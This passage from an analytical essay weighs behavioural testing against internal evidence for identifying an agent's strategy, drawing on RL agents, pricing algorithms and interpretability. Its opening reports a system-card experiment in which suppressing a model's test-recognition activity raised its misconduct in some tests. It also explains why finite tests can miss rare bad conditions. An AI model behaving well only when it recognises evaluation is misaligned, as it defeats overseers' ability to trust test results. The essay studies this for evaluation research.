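The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports an experiment that bears on the counts of misconduct discussed in the previous section. Anthropic identified patterns of internal activity that accompany a model's recognition that it is in a test, and suppressed them while the model took misconduct tests. In some of these tests, the model then misbehaved more often, so its good results had apparently depended in part on recognising the tests. Suppressing internal activity can also disturb a model in other ways, so such an experiment needs a comparison with equally large changes that are unrelated to recognising tests.

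### Is a strategy anything beyond behaviour?

One view is that a strategy consists entirely of what an agent would do across all possible conditions. If two agents would act identically everywhere, no user could be harmed by mistaking one for the other. On this view, testers need better test conditions. One change to the lamp was enough to distinguish the remembering agent from the coin-flipper, and moving the coin was enough to distinguish the possible strategies in CoinRun.

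This view works best for the pricing agents. A list of the price an agent would choose in each of the 225 states completely describes its behaviour, and two such lists are enough to calculate whether any deviation would be profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote punishing strategies by hand into tables of the same size, so a plain lookup table can carry out a punishing strategy if it has the right entries.

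Most agents cannot be tested under all possible conditions. A situation with 30 features that can each be present or absent has more than a billion combinations. If an agent behaves badly in only one of them, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it. Adding tests does not solve this unless they cover every condition, because some policy would pass them all and fail in a condition that was not tested.

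People who think internal evidence is necessary point to this gap. Examining an agent's internals can rule out whole families of rival strategies at once. For instance, a network with no memory can't be following a rule about a lamp it saw earlier, and we can know that without testing every history. Internal access can also let testers study conditions that are hard to create from outside. They may not be able to build an evaluation that a model mistakes for real use, but they may be able to suppress the internal activity that goes with recognising an evaluation.

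Advocates of behavioural evidence can fairly reply that a label such as "tracks the cheese" is a hypothesis, and that testing it means editing the channels and watching what the agent does, which is another behavioural experiment also limited to a finite number of trials. Highlighting the parts of an input that seem to matter is even less reliable. Huber and colleagues cite work that questions whether such highlights faithfully represent an agent's reasoning. Full access to an agent doesn't guarantee agreement about its strategy either. Calvano and colleagues knew exactly what their algorithms would do in any state, but economists still disagree about whether to call that behaviour punishment.

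The behavioural view is probably right about what a strategy is, since a claimed difference that could never affect any action would explain nothing. But behavioural tests are not always enough to identify a strategy. They are enough for an agent with 225 states, because a tester can check every state. With a language model, a tester has to generalise from the conditions tried to the rest, and needs some reason to expect the same rule to hold there. Knowledge of the mechanism can provide that reason, if it correctly predicts the agent's behaviour in a condition that nobody used to find the mechanism.
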